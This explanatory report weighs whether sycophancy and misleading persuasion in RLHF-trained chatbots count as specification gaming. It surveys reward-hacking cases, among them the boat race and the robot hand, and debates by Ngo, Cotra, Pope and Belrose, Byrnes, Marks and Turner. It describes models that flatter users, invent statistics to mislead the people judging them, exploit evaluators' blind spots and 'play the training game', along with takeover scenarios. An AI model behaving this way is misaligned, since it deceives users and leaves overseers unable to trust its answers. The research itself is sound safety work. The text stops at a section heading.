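# Sycophancy and misleading persuasion in language models as evidence about specification gaming

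## Gaming a reward function and pleasing a human rater

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective without doing what the people who set it intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of around 60 examples from AI research. In one, a robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block upside down instead. In another, a simulated robot meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The term classical gaming covers cases like these, from video games, simulated robots and artificial evolution, in which the agent learned without any human text.

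Chatbots learn differently. Developers first train them on an enormous body of human writing, then train them to give answers that people rate highly. Some of the resulting models agree with people who are wrong, and some argue convincingly for false answers. Both habits can earn approval without giving the accurate help that the developers wanted, so they look like specification gaming. Researchers disagree about whether they are evidence of the same thing as the flipped block.

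### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of classical gaming, in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning. In this trial-and-error method, the agent acts and receives a number (the reward), and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Most people take the aim of CoastRunners to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers used that score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with a good race.

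The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet on average it scored 20 percent higher than human players. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a "shaping reward", meaning a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn, while in OpenAI's own account they were simply the game's score. Either way, the learning algorithm worked correctly and the error was in the specification.

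The agent was trained to raise its score and had no concept of what people mean by a race. OpenAI suggested supplying what was missing through demonstrations by human players, nearly all of whom would head for the finish, through some human feedback on the agent's play, or through training on many similar games, which might yield a "common sense" reward for finishing. People already have much of this knowledge when they start an unfamiliar game. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) altered a game to mask different kinds of prior knowledge and found that removing some of it raised the time human players needed from 2 minutes to over 20. Reinforcement-learning agents, by comparison, took millions of inputs to solve even the simplest Atari games.

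A reward can come from human judgment as well as from a formula or a game score. In another case listed by Krakovna and colleagues, a human evaluator judged whether a robotic hand was grasping an object, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The agent was not trained on human text, yet it exploited a limit on what the evaluator could see. Chatbots also learn from people's judgments of their output, but they have already learned a great deal before that training begins.

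### From predicting text to earning approval

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. To illustrate the recipe, suppose someone types, "Why does the colour red make bulls so angry?" The premise is false. Cattle do not see red as people do, and bulls charge at the cape because it moves.

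**Predicting text.** The first stage produces a base model, which is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the web, books and code. In *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF, Lambert puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more and calls the result "a glorified autocomplete model". Given the question about bulls, a base model might continue with more trivia questions, a forum reply that repeats the myth, or a paragraph that corrects it. The probability of each continuation depends on what people have written. The human prior is this spread of probabilities over answers before anyone optimizes a reward. It includes flattery, bluffing and everything else that people do in writing. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) notes that language models can imitate persuasive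 and manipulative tactics.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write example answers and the model trains to imitate them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the whole project and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. A contractor who knew about cattle would write that the colour red isn't what angers bulls. After enough examples, the model answers questions instead of continuing them. It might now correct the premise about bulls four times in five, and one time in five accept it and explain that red reminds bulls of blood.

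**Collecting comparisons.** A rater is a paid annotator or user whose judgments of a model's answers are used to train it. The InstructGPT raters ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. When its criteria conflicted, the project put helpfulness to the user first during training. It asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. A rater who knows about cattle will rank the answer that corrects the myth above the one that tells the story about blood, but a rater who grew up with the myth and has many answers left to rank may well do the opposite.

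**Fitting a reward model.** Human judgment is slow and expensive, so a second model learns to predict it. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single number. Training fits these numbers so that the difference between two scores gives the odds that a rater would choose one answer over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If the story about blood scores 1.2 and the correction 0.4, the predicted chance that a rater picks the story is about 69 percent. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from with 72 percent accuracy, and those of other raters with about 70 percent. The score is an estimate of what raters would choose. Whether the chosen answer is true enters only so far as it affected their choice.

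**Optimizing against the reward model.** In the last stage, the model answers new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), and the reward model scores each answer without a human rater. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the story about blood scores higher than the correction, its share of the answers will tend to grow from one in five. A KL penalty, which is a cost for moving away from the starting model's distribution over answers, limits this growth. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit over-optimization, in which the score keeps climbing while the quality of the answers falls. Optimization pressure, written β, is how strongly training favours reward over staying near the starting model. This report follows *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), where a larger β means more pressure. Ouyang and colleagues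 use β for the weight of the penalty, so in their notation a larger β means less pressure.

Preference training is any later stage that trains a model on comparisons between answers. It includes RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

The recipe did much of what OpenAI hoped. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 base model of the same size 85 percent of the time. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. But it could still fail to notice a false premise in an instruction, as in the bulls example. Rater approval often goes with accuracy, and problems arise in the cases where it doesn't.

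Training has since become more complex. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on many reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. According to Lambert, AI systems now supply much of the feedback that people once gave. The KL penalty is also becoming less common. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for training agents, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, leave it out. Part of the reason is that automatic checks, such as running a program to see whether it works, are much harder to over-optimize than a reward model, though no such check exists for most open-ended questions.

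### Sycophancy and misleading persuasion

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a person at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. A user asked GPT-4 which country was the largest producer of rice in 2020, and the model correctly named China. The user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model apologized and changed its answer to India.

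The story about bulls and blood is sycophantic too, even though the user states no opinion, because the question presupposes the false belief. Shapira and colleagues count beliefs that a prompt implies as well as those it states, and exclude mistakes that a model would make without that signal. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also excludes such mistakes, by testing a model only on questions it answers correctly under a neutral prompt. It separates agreement from praise as well. If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, a model that repeats the 5 is agreeing, and one that tells the user "You are brilliant" is flattering, whatever it then says about the answer.

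An answer can agree with the user without being sycophantic, since people are often right and sympathy is often appropriate. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for sycophancy. The user must give a cue, such as a belief, a leading question or pushback; the answer must shift toward the cue; and the shift must make the answer a worse guide to the truth, for instance by leaving a false premise unexamined. A model that changes its answer because the user has given good evidence meets the first two conditions but not the third.

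Misleading persuasion is making a wrong answer more convincing to the person judging it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, call the unintended form "U-Sophistry". They gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. One question was about the effects of redirecting money toward open-access journals, and the model wrongly chose the option that publishers would gain funds. Before RLHF, it defended this choice with loose general reasoning, but after RLHF it used fabricated statistics, including a supposed gain of $1.7 billion a year to the UK economy. The person judging the answer agreed and cited the statistics as a reason.

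The two behaviours differ in where the false belief starts. The user who asks why red angers bulls already believes that it does, and the sycophantic answer matches that belief. The person judging the answer about journals may have had no view on publishers' funds beforehand, and the argument could create one. In the terms of Li and colleagues, misleading persuasion needs no cue. If the user had asked neutrally, "What makes a bull charge at the cape?", a model that answered "the colour" and backed this with a made-up study would have no belief to match but would still be misleading. An answer can also do both, by confirming a user's mistake and supplying new, false grounds for it.

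Some evidence suggests that sycophancy and persuasion affect people differently. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 616 participants, most of whom had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o about feminism. When the model was instructed to hold a position, participants' opinions moved toward that position. Sycophancy appeared in nearly every conversation and was not associated with opinion change, though it did affect how people experienced the conversation. This is weak evidence about sycophancy's power to persuade, because very few conversations lacked it and the topic was a contested opinion with no right answer. It is a better reason to measure sycophancy and persuasion separately.

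Wen and colleagues distinguish what developers want, such as a correct answer, from what a person approves in limited time and from the score used in training. They class the boat race as unintended but not misleading. The boat exploited the score, but anyone who watched it circle could see that it was not racing. In misleading persuasion, the model also wins the approval of the person judging it.

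### Where an exploit comes from and why training keeps it

Any exploit raises two questions that are easy to confuse: where its particular form comes from, and what makes training favour it.

The form of the boat's behaviour came from the layout of the game and the agent's trial and error. The game happened to have a lagoon where three targets reappeared at a rate that suited a boat turning in a circle. Training favoured circling because the game gave points for hitting targets but not for finishing. The story about bulls and blood is something a person might say, and its form could come from the base model's training text, the examples in supervised fine-tuning or later training. Training favours the story if the reward model scores it above the correction.

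Best-of-N, the simplest kind of optimization, shows that the two questions are distinct. It draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose the model tells the story about blood one time in five, and the reward model scores every such answer above every correction. The chosen answer then repeats the myth 59 percent of the time with N = 4 (1 − 0.8⁴) and 97 percent of the time with N = 16. If the model never told the story, the figure would be zero for any N, however much the reward favoured it. If the model told it just as often but the reward model scored corrections higher, the chosen answer at N = 4 would repeat the myth only when all four answers did, which happens 0.16 percent of the time (0.2⁴).

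Shapira and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about RLHF. Sycophancy grows when agreeing answers are over-represented among the starting model's high-scoring answers, and optimization pressure amplifies this bias without creating it. Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning updates the model and then samples from the updated model, so over many rounds it can reach behaviour that the starting model almost never produced. An agent with no human examples to start from depends entirely on this process, but how much a language model depends on it is an empirical question.

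The dispute is over what sycophancy and misleading persuasion add to the older evidence from boats, blocks and simulated robots. On one view they are the same failure, except that the reward is a person's approval instead of points. On a second view the analogy fails, because a model that has learned from human text already has human ways of pleasing and persuading, and may show them for reasons unrelated to any flaw in its reward. On a third view, human text shapes the form the exploit takes, and training selects that exploit because the reward is flawed.

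## The view that sycophancy is ordinary specification gaming

People who see sycophancy as ordinary specification gaming argue that developers want accurate and useful answers but reward raters' approval, because they can't measure accuracy directly for most questions. The two differ wherever raters misjudge an answer. If most raters share the myth about bulls, training favours the story about blood, much as it favoured circling in the boat's case. The argument applies whether the model picked up the story from a web forum, from a contractor's example or by chance.

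Krakovna and colleagues likewise put no condition on how the agent learned. One of their examples is a student who copies another student's homework. The student may well have picked up copying from other people, but it is still gaming, because the grade rewards right answers and the teacher wanted the student to learn.

Krakovna and colleagues treat human feedback as one more way to specify a task. It is useful because people can often recognize a good outcome they could not write as a formula. But a reward model learned from people's judgments can be wrong because they misjudged what they saw, or because the model generalizes badly to situations they never judged. An agent acting in the real world might also change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. They imagine a traffic system that could earn high reward by giving useful directions, or by nudging people toward destinations that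 are easier to reach.

### The robot hand

The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object is the case that best connects the older examples to chatbots. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gave the original account while announcing a method, developed with DeepMind, for teaching an agent a task without writing a reward function. Krakovna and colleagues credit the case to the accompanying paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017). That paper describes the method in detail, but its main tests are eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, none of which involves grasping.

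The agent starts by moving at random. From time to time, a person sees two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls it a tie or says they can't tell. A reward model learns to predict these choices with the formula that InstructGPT's reward models later used, except that a clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards over the clip. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to increase the predicted reward, and the person keeps comparing new clips as the agent's behaviour changes.

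No human text enters this loop. In the paper's robot experiments, the agent began with random settings, and the reward model was a network with two layers of 64 units. The raters read written instructions, but the agent's only guidance about the task came from their choices. This was often enough. Agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. OpenAI also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of an evaluator's time. Writing a reward function for the backflip took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

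The agent probably learned to hover the hand between the camera and the object from random movements that happened to cross the line of sight. A clip of such a movement looks more like a grasp than a clip of the hand waving elsewhere. Once an evaluator prefers such a clip, the reward model scores similar positions higher and the agent takes them up more often. The agent can learn this without any concept of a camera, a person or a trick. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for evaluators to judge.

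The same limit applies to the whole method. Anything raters cannot perceive affects the reward only if it changes something they can perceive. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to judge only what they saw in a clip, and removed the penalty for large torques (twisting forces) from the robot tasks because a person watching a video cannot see torque.

Another failure in the same research had a different cause from the hand's. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* classes this as reward hacking and explains that the reward model had to extrapolate to situations nobody had judged, and could overestimate their reward. More comparisons would help in that case, since a rater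 who knows the game can see that an endless volley wins no points. They would not have helped with the hand while evaluators could not judge depth, because the evaluators would have misjudged the new clips too. On this view, sycophancy resembles the hand because the mistake lies with the person judging.

The hand example is a single anecdote, and OpenAI does not report how many evaluators took part or how often they were fooled. The example shows that training on human approval can produce a deceptive appearance in a system that had no human writing to copy, but not that this is common.

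### Exploiting human fallibility

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, apply the argument to language models and to future systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Their examples of reward hacking include game-playing agents that exploit bugs, the robot hand, and language models whose text gets very high scores from a reward model but low ones from people. They expect RLHF to encourage models to "exploit human fallibility to gain high reward".

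On their account, the important difference between a language model and a robot hand is knowledge. A model trained on much of the internet may have knowledge of what its supervisors look for and what they tend to miss. Ngo and colleagues use the term situational awareness for the ability to apply such knowledge to the model's own circumstances. A model with enough situational awareness could behave as intended most of the time and exploit a flaw only where it predicts that nobody will notice. One of their examples is matching a supervisor's stated views, whether or not they are true.

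In this argument, human text matters mainly as a source of information about raters. A crude form of the pattern can arise without human text. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment with digital organisms, which are self-copying computer programs. The organisms evolved to recognize when they were being evaluated, stop an unwanted behaviour and resume it afterwards.

Ngo and colleagues also doubt that penalties will solve the problem, since penalising the misbehaviour that supervisors catch favours the kind they miss. If supervisors regularly reward answers based on false beliefs, a model could learn the goal of being as convincing as possible, which would get more reward than telling the truth. This comes close to predicting misleading persuasion, but it is a conjecture in a position paper, and Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that many of their concepts remain abstract or informal.

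Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had made a more detailed version of the case in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). Cotra imagines a company that trains a powerful model called Alex to predict text and video, then to imitate people using computers, and finally to earn reward, much of it from human judgments. Cotra argues that this would lead Alex to "play the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to the people in charge and knowingly disregarding what they intended whenever doing so earns more reward.

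Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward by hiding or softening the discovery than by reporting it. Modern evaluators presumably have blind spots too. Alex could also increase its reward through milder tactics, such as seeming more hardworking or thoughtful than it is, much as a barista gets tips by being charming.

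In the appendices, Cotra considers whether hiring better evaluators would help. If Alex answers questions from people who think the Earth is flat, while better-informed people grade its honesty, it has a reason to tell the flat-earthers the truth. But the company will have some best-informed group of evaluators, and Alex could act as though that group were always watching, which would give it a reason to exploit that group's mistakes. Another suggestion is to use many kinds of evaluators, so that their errors cancel out. Cotra grants that this might make Alex less manipulative, but notes that some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone.

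These arguments appeared before most of the published evidence on sycophancy. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) described "Sycophants", models that perform well in training because they seek short-term approval in ways that are bad in the long run. Ngo's first version of the paper, from August 2022, suggested that models trained to talk to people might learn to value approval, and so withhold unwelcome information or play down evidence of mistakes. By 2024, Ngo and colleagues could cite studies, including one by Sharma and colleagues, in which models matched people's stated views.

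This supports the argument, but only modestly, because anyone who expected chatbots to pick up human manners from human writing would also have predicted flattery.

### From an incentive to a behaviour

Rater errors don't always make approval fail. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless raters by assuming that one choice in ten was random, and random mistakes don't favour any particular behaviour. Even a shared mistake may not make approval fail. If raters prefer the story about blood 40 percent of the time, a reward model that fits their choices will score the correction about 0.4 higher, and training will favour the correction. If they prefer the story 60 percent of the time, the story will score higher by the same amount, and training will favour it.

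However, raters who are right on average can still reward falsehoods. Suppose they judge well on 60 percent of questions but badly on the other 40 percent, which touch on popular myths. A model that cannot tell the two groups apart does best by being accurate throughout, but one that can does better by repeating the myths on the second group. This is why Ngo and Cotra put so much emphasis on what a model has learned about its raters. As it learns more about them, it can exploit errors that once looked like noise.

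Even a clear incentive does not guarantee that training will find the behaviour it rewards. In the driving game Enduro, for example, passing other cars earns points, but in the 2017 research a standard agent learning from the score had trouble because random driving rarely gets past a car. Agents trained on human feedback did better, since raters gave credit for any progress toward passing. Exploits can be just as hard to find by chance. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a weaker algorithm may miss an intricate exploit and end up closer to what the designer wanted.

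Cotra recognizes this gap. By "incentivized", Cotra means only that playing the training game would earn more than the alternatives, and treats it as a further question whether training would find that strategy. Cotra thinks it would, and answers several arguments to the contrary:

- Honesty might be simpler for a network to learn than keeping one set of beliefs and presenting another. Cotra allows that this could matter if honesty earned almost as much reward, but expects human blind spots to make the difference in reward large.
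- A model might absorb an aversion to cheating early on, while it is too clumsy to get away with it, as children do with stealing. Cotra doubts that the aversion would survive large and consistent rewards for deception, and notes that a model that has read about reinforcement learning is hardly an impressionable child.
- Deep learning often generalizes better than theory suggests it should. Cotra replies that "better" here has usually meant finding behaviour that earns high reward, which is exactly the worry.

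These replies are reasonable, but they rest more on judgment than on measurement. Cotra says it would be persuasive if researchers showed that a model can recognize red, rewarded it for approaching red objects, predicted that it would instead approach purple ones, and turned out to be right. Doing this repeatedly and in many domains would show that they understood how training leads models to pursue something other than what was rewarded. This standard is demanding and puts most of the burden of proof on the optimists.

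The argument is even weaker on the size of the effect, since it would fit a model that flatters in one answer out of a thousand as well as one that flatters in half of them. It implies that training favors falsehoods in cases where raters predictably prefer them, but how much sycophancy results depends on how common those cases are, how strongly training pushes the model toward the preferred answers, and what else the reward includes. InstructGPT's gains in truthfulness suggest that raters also catch many errors.

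An exploit also doesn't show that a model is seeking reward. The robot hand almost certainly wasn't seeking reward in any sense that involves knowing what reward is. Training made a rewarded movement more frequent. Ngo's 2022 version separates a model's goals from the reward function that shaped them, and Cotra finds it "very plausible" that Alex would end up with other motives, just as evolution selected people for reproductive success but left them wanting companionship and prestige. Cotra also wrote in 2022 that the models of the time lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game. If Cotra was right, the sycophancy that researchers found in those models was not a deliberate strategy for earning reward.

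Cotra's prediction of an AI takeover depends on much stronger claims about planning and motives than the view that sycophancy is specification gaming, which requires only that a flawed reward made sycophancy more common. Researchers still have to show this for chatbots, which, unlike the robot hand, might flatter and bluff even if raters had never rewarded them for it.

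## The view that learning from human text breaks the analogy

People gave the agent in CoastRunners only the game and its points, so it could easily end up playing in a way that no human player would. A language model learns from human writing before its training on approval begins, and that writing includes salespeople flattering customers and students bluffing their way through exams. If the model then flatters a user, it may simply be imitating people.

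On this view, the faults of language models are mostly familiar human faults. People have long experience of flattery, so they can recognize it and train a model out of it. Because the model copied the habit from human text, sycophancy reveals little about agents that find strange solutions for themselves. The simulated robot that slid along with its legs hooked together surprised its designers, but a chatbot that gives way when a user objects is less surprising because many nervous junior employees do the same.

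Chatbots do seem to pick up some human habits that training did not reward. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written by three researchers at Anthropic, gives several examples. One of Anthropic's Claude models, while running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver products in person, dressed in a blazer and tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning and decisions tended to be worse when it did. A reward for playing well would discourage panic, so the panic most likely comes from human writing about people under pressure. The source of flattery is less clear, because raters may well reward it.

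### Human values and human feedback

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose drew hopeful conclusions from human data and feedback, arguing in part that human values are easy to learn. In passages that Mikhail Samin quotes and disputes in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), they reason that almost everyone in a society shares its values and that children learn them within a few years, so the values can't be very complex. They add that language models can already judge the morality of complicated actions. They argue that an AI that learns morality first will want to help people keep it moral as it grows more powerful.

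Pope and Belrose's argument about feedback starts by comparing training an AI with raising a child. Parents can only reward and punish a child from the outside, and children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents want. An AI system's developers, by contrast, decide what to reward, and the training algorithm then adjusts the network's internal settings directly. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) quotes their summary that people are an AI's "innate reward system".

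In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Belrose praised RLHF for turning uncontrollable language models into helpful and harmless assistants. Some critics thought RLHF only taught a model to play a nicer character without adopting that character's goals. Belrose replied that internalizing a goal means something like continuing to pursue it in new situations, so the question is how well training generalizes. By that standard, whether an assistant has learned honesty or flattery depends on which it keeps up in unfamiliar conversations.

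If Pope and Belrose are right, sycophancy should be easier to fix than the robot hand's false grasp. The agent controlling the hand had no concept of grasping, let alone of the difference between grasping an object and appearing to. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about honesty and flattery before anyone rewards it for either, so developers only have to favour honesty, not teach the difference between the two.

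Samin objects that knowing what people want doesn't make a system care about it. A model that understands the difference between honesty and flattery could use that understanding to flatter more effectively, much as Ngo and Cotra feared.

Byrnes adds a narrower correction to Pope and Belrose, who emphasise the simplicity of people's innate drives. A reward model in RLHF approximates adult preferences, which differ from innate drives. Whatever innate drive lies behind laughter, for instance, has little resemblance to an adult's sense of humour. The correction matters for sycophancy because adult preferences include a liking for agreement and reflect what the adult already believes.

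### If future systems imitate less

Byrnes's main objection is that Pope and Belrose treat the behaviour of current language models as evidence about the most powerful future systems, which Byrnes expects to learn differently. Byrnes's example is "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would rely on reinforcement learning and keep changing its own network as it worked. Byrnes asks Pope and Belrose to agree in advance to disavow their essay if developers train powerful AI in a meaningfully different way from current language models. They could still claim that such an AI would be easy to control, but they would need a new argument.

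One difference Byrnes describes is in how language models and people imitate. A model trained to predict text outputs the text it predicts will come next, so it needs no desire to imitate anyone. People imitate others because they want to, and past rewards have shaped that desire. Byrnes also thinks that most of a chatbot's behavioural inclinations come from learning to predict text, and that RLHF is only a fine-tuning step.

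This is close to the view that sycophancy is imitation, though Byrnes's conclusion is less comforting. If chatbots behave well because they imitate people, we can't infer that an AI that learns in another way will also behave well. The same reasoning applies to flattery, which is not evidence that such an AI would cheat if chatbots flatter because they imitate people.

In a comment on Byrnes's post, Belrose denied that the argument depends on future AI being anything like a language model. Belrose said it works for almost any system that developers align by directly optimizing its internals rather than by offering it rewards and punishments. Belrose also saw no reason why the differences between human imitation and a language model's should matter for safety.

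The reply may preserve the essay's optimism, but it makes human text less important to the argument, so it doesn't help show that human text breaks the analogy. It is also hard to reconcile with the older evidence. The training algorithm directly adjusted the network controlling the robot hand, and the agent got better at seeming to grasp. Direct adjustment moves a system toward whatever behaviour earns reward, including behaviour that evaluators reward by mistake.

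### The assistant as a character

The persona selection model is a more detailed account of what chatbots learn from human text. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers and are unsure how complete it is. They argue that a language model learning to predict text learns to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. Later training refines one of these, the Assistant, the character users talk to. Anthropic's shorter statement, *The persona selection model*, places the refinements "roughly within the space of existing personas".

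On this view, training that favours a particular answer should make the Assistant generally more like the sort of character who would give that answer. Marks and colleagues use this rule to explain a surprising result. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, and it then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code may well be malicious, so the training made the Assistant more malicious. The broader change didn't occur when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, because doing as asked isn't a sign of malice.

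The same rule applies to the story about bulls and blood. A person who tells it might believe the myth, might not have checked it, or might habitually tell people what they want to hear. If training on such answers strengthens the people-pleaser, the Assistant should also praise bad poems and back down when users object, even if no rater ever rewarded either behavior. If sycophancy does spread from one kind of conversation to another, that would be a real difference from classical gaming. The boat's behavior could not have spread this way, because its agent had no stock of human characters to draw on.

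Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in AI to look familiar, since it would come from traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. They also expect the network to represent deception by the Assistant much as it represents deception by people in text. They cite a 2024 study in which Templeton and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that was strong when the model read text in which people were sycophantic. Adding that pattern to the network's activity made the assistant sycophantic too. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns that control a model's character traits, and lists sycophancy as an example of an unwelcome change. Developers could use such tools to look for flattery inside the network before a rater notices it.

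Marks and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may overestimate how much a model took from human text, because patterns learned from that text may be easier to interpret than the ones the model formed later. In one comparison, fewer than 1 percent of the patterns were specific to the model after its later training. But the new patterns that researchers have found often relate to refusals, emotions or how the model responds to false information, which a sycophantic model handles badly.

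Inheritance is also becoming harder to separate from reward, because developers train many new models partly on answers from older ones. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that if the persona selection model is right, training on an older model's answers teaches the new model to be the same kind of character. A sycophantic model could therefore pass its sycophancy on to a successor whose own raters never rewarded it. The successor's flattery would be imitation, but partly of behaviour that an earlier reward had produced. Forethought expects narrow, easily noticed habits to be fairly simple to train away and general attitudes to be harder.

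The persona selection model also allows that a flawed reward can still shape a system's behavior. Marks and colleagues imagine developers who train an assistant to keep users engaged. The network might learn to pick whichever character holds a given user's attention. No character would need to have engagement as a goal, and each reply would still read like something a person might say, but the system as a whole would pursue engagement because training had rewarded it.

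Another of their examples involves two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows only about events up to 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who doesn't know. Similarly, on the question about bulls, the model could switch to a character who sincerely believes that red enrages them. That character would not be flattering anyone, so a search for internal signs of flattery might find nothing, but the user would still get the answer that raters preferred.

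The more that later training adds, the less a chatbot's behaviour may be explained by characters learned from text. Networks that learned Go by reinforcement alone, without human games, reached superhuman strength, so capable behaviour doesn't have to come from imitation. Marks and colleagues think that a language model will usually reuse the characters it has, because that is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. The evidence they cite is mixed. In one study, language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Developers increased later training substantially during 2025. Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account predicting behaviour less well, but thought it might in future. Under strong enough optimization, a model's output may stop resembling anything a person would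 write.

### Gaming a specification without seeking reward

The AI researcher Alex Turner accepts that language models often game specifications. A coding model might, for example, write the expected answers to a set of tests into its program instead of writing a program that works. But Turner denies that such behaviour shows a model seeking reward for its own sake, a narrower claim that people sometimes mistake for a denial that models game specifications. The robot hand wasn't seeking reward either, so the distinction does not count against calling sycophancy specification gaming.

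On Turner's definition, a system is a reward seeker only if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. A flattering chatbot would meet this standard if it would rather raise its recorded score with no user to please than please a user whose rating would never count. Flattery in ordinary conversations can't show whether a chatbot has this preference, because pleasing the user and earning the reward usually go together in training. A model's written reasoning may not show it either, because a model that writes that it wants a high reward could be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how people write about AI.

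Turner points to an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude, in gradual steps, to alter its own reward function. Claude did so in well under 1 percent of trials. This is some evidence against reward seeking, but only the kind that involves tampering. A model that values reward could also pursue it by giving whatever answers score best, and Turner knows of no reliable test for that.

Turner also gave up one of the arguments for this position. In 2022 Turner reasoned that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it. An agent early in training can't think about reward because it doesn't know that reward exists, so other motives should take hold first. This may be true of the boat, but Turner had not fully appreciated that language models are already "literate" before reinforcement learning begins. Their training text describes rewards and machines that will do anything to get them,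 so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts of that kind from the start. Turner now considers reward seeking more likely than before, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

People have written a great deal about AI going wrong, so a model can learn strange behaviour from human text as well as ordinary human faults. In an example from Marks and colleagues, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was to make paperclips. Nobody is likely to have rewarded Claude for wanting paperclips, but they are a stock example in writing about AI takeover.

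### Inherited habits under a flawed reward

A system can develop a fault that people also have without copying it from them. The robot hand that lined itself up between the camera and the object used the same trick as tourists who pose for photographs as if holding up the Leaning Tower of Pisa, but the agent had never seen a photograph. A system could also learn flattery by trial and error, if it talked to enough people who liked being flattered.

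Raters can also recognize a kind of fault without recognizing every case of it. Most would probably agree that a chatbot shouldn't flatter people, but a rater who believes the myth about bulls won't see the story about blood as flattery. Training on raters' judgments can therefore remove the flattery they notice, but it also strengthens whatever flattery they miss.

Sam Marks, who later co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, raised this problem in another comment on Byrnes's post. Marks wrote that "good priors won't save us" if the reward systematically favours looking good to evaluators over being good. Marks allowed that stopping training before the model learned to deceive could be an exception, but wanted a stronger argument that the model would be reliably aligned by then.

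The argument that the analogy breaks is stronger when it concerns whether training will find strategies that no person has thought of. If the model could flatter people from the start, sycophancy is weak evidence on that question. It can still be evidence about the reward, because training can make an inherited habit more common. Measuring how often base models flatter people would show how much of the habit was inherited, but not how later training changed it.

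A cleaner test would start with two copies of the same model. Raters who know about cattle would train one, and raters who believe the myth would train the other. Both copies would have learned from the same text, so if the second told the story about blood more often, the text could not explain the difference.

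## The view that human text supplies the exploit and the reward selects it

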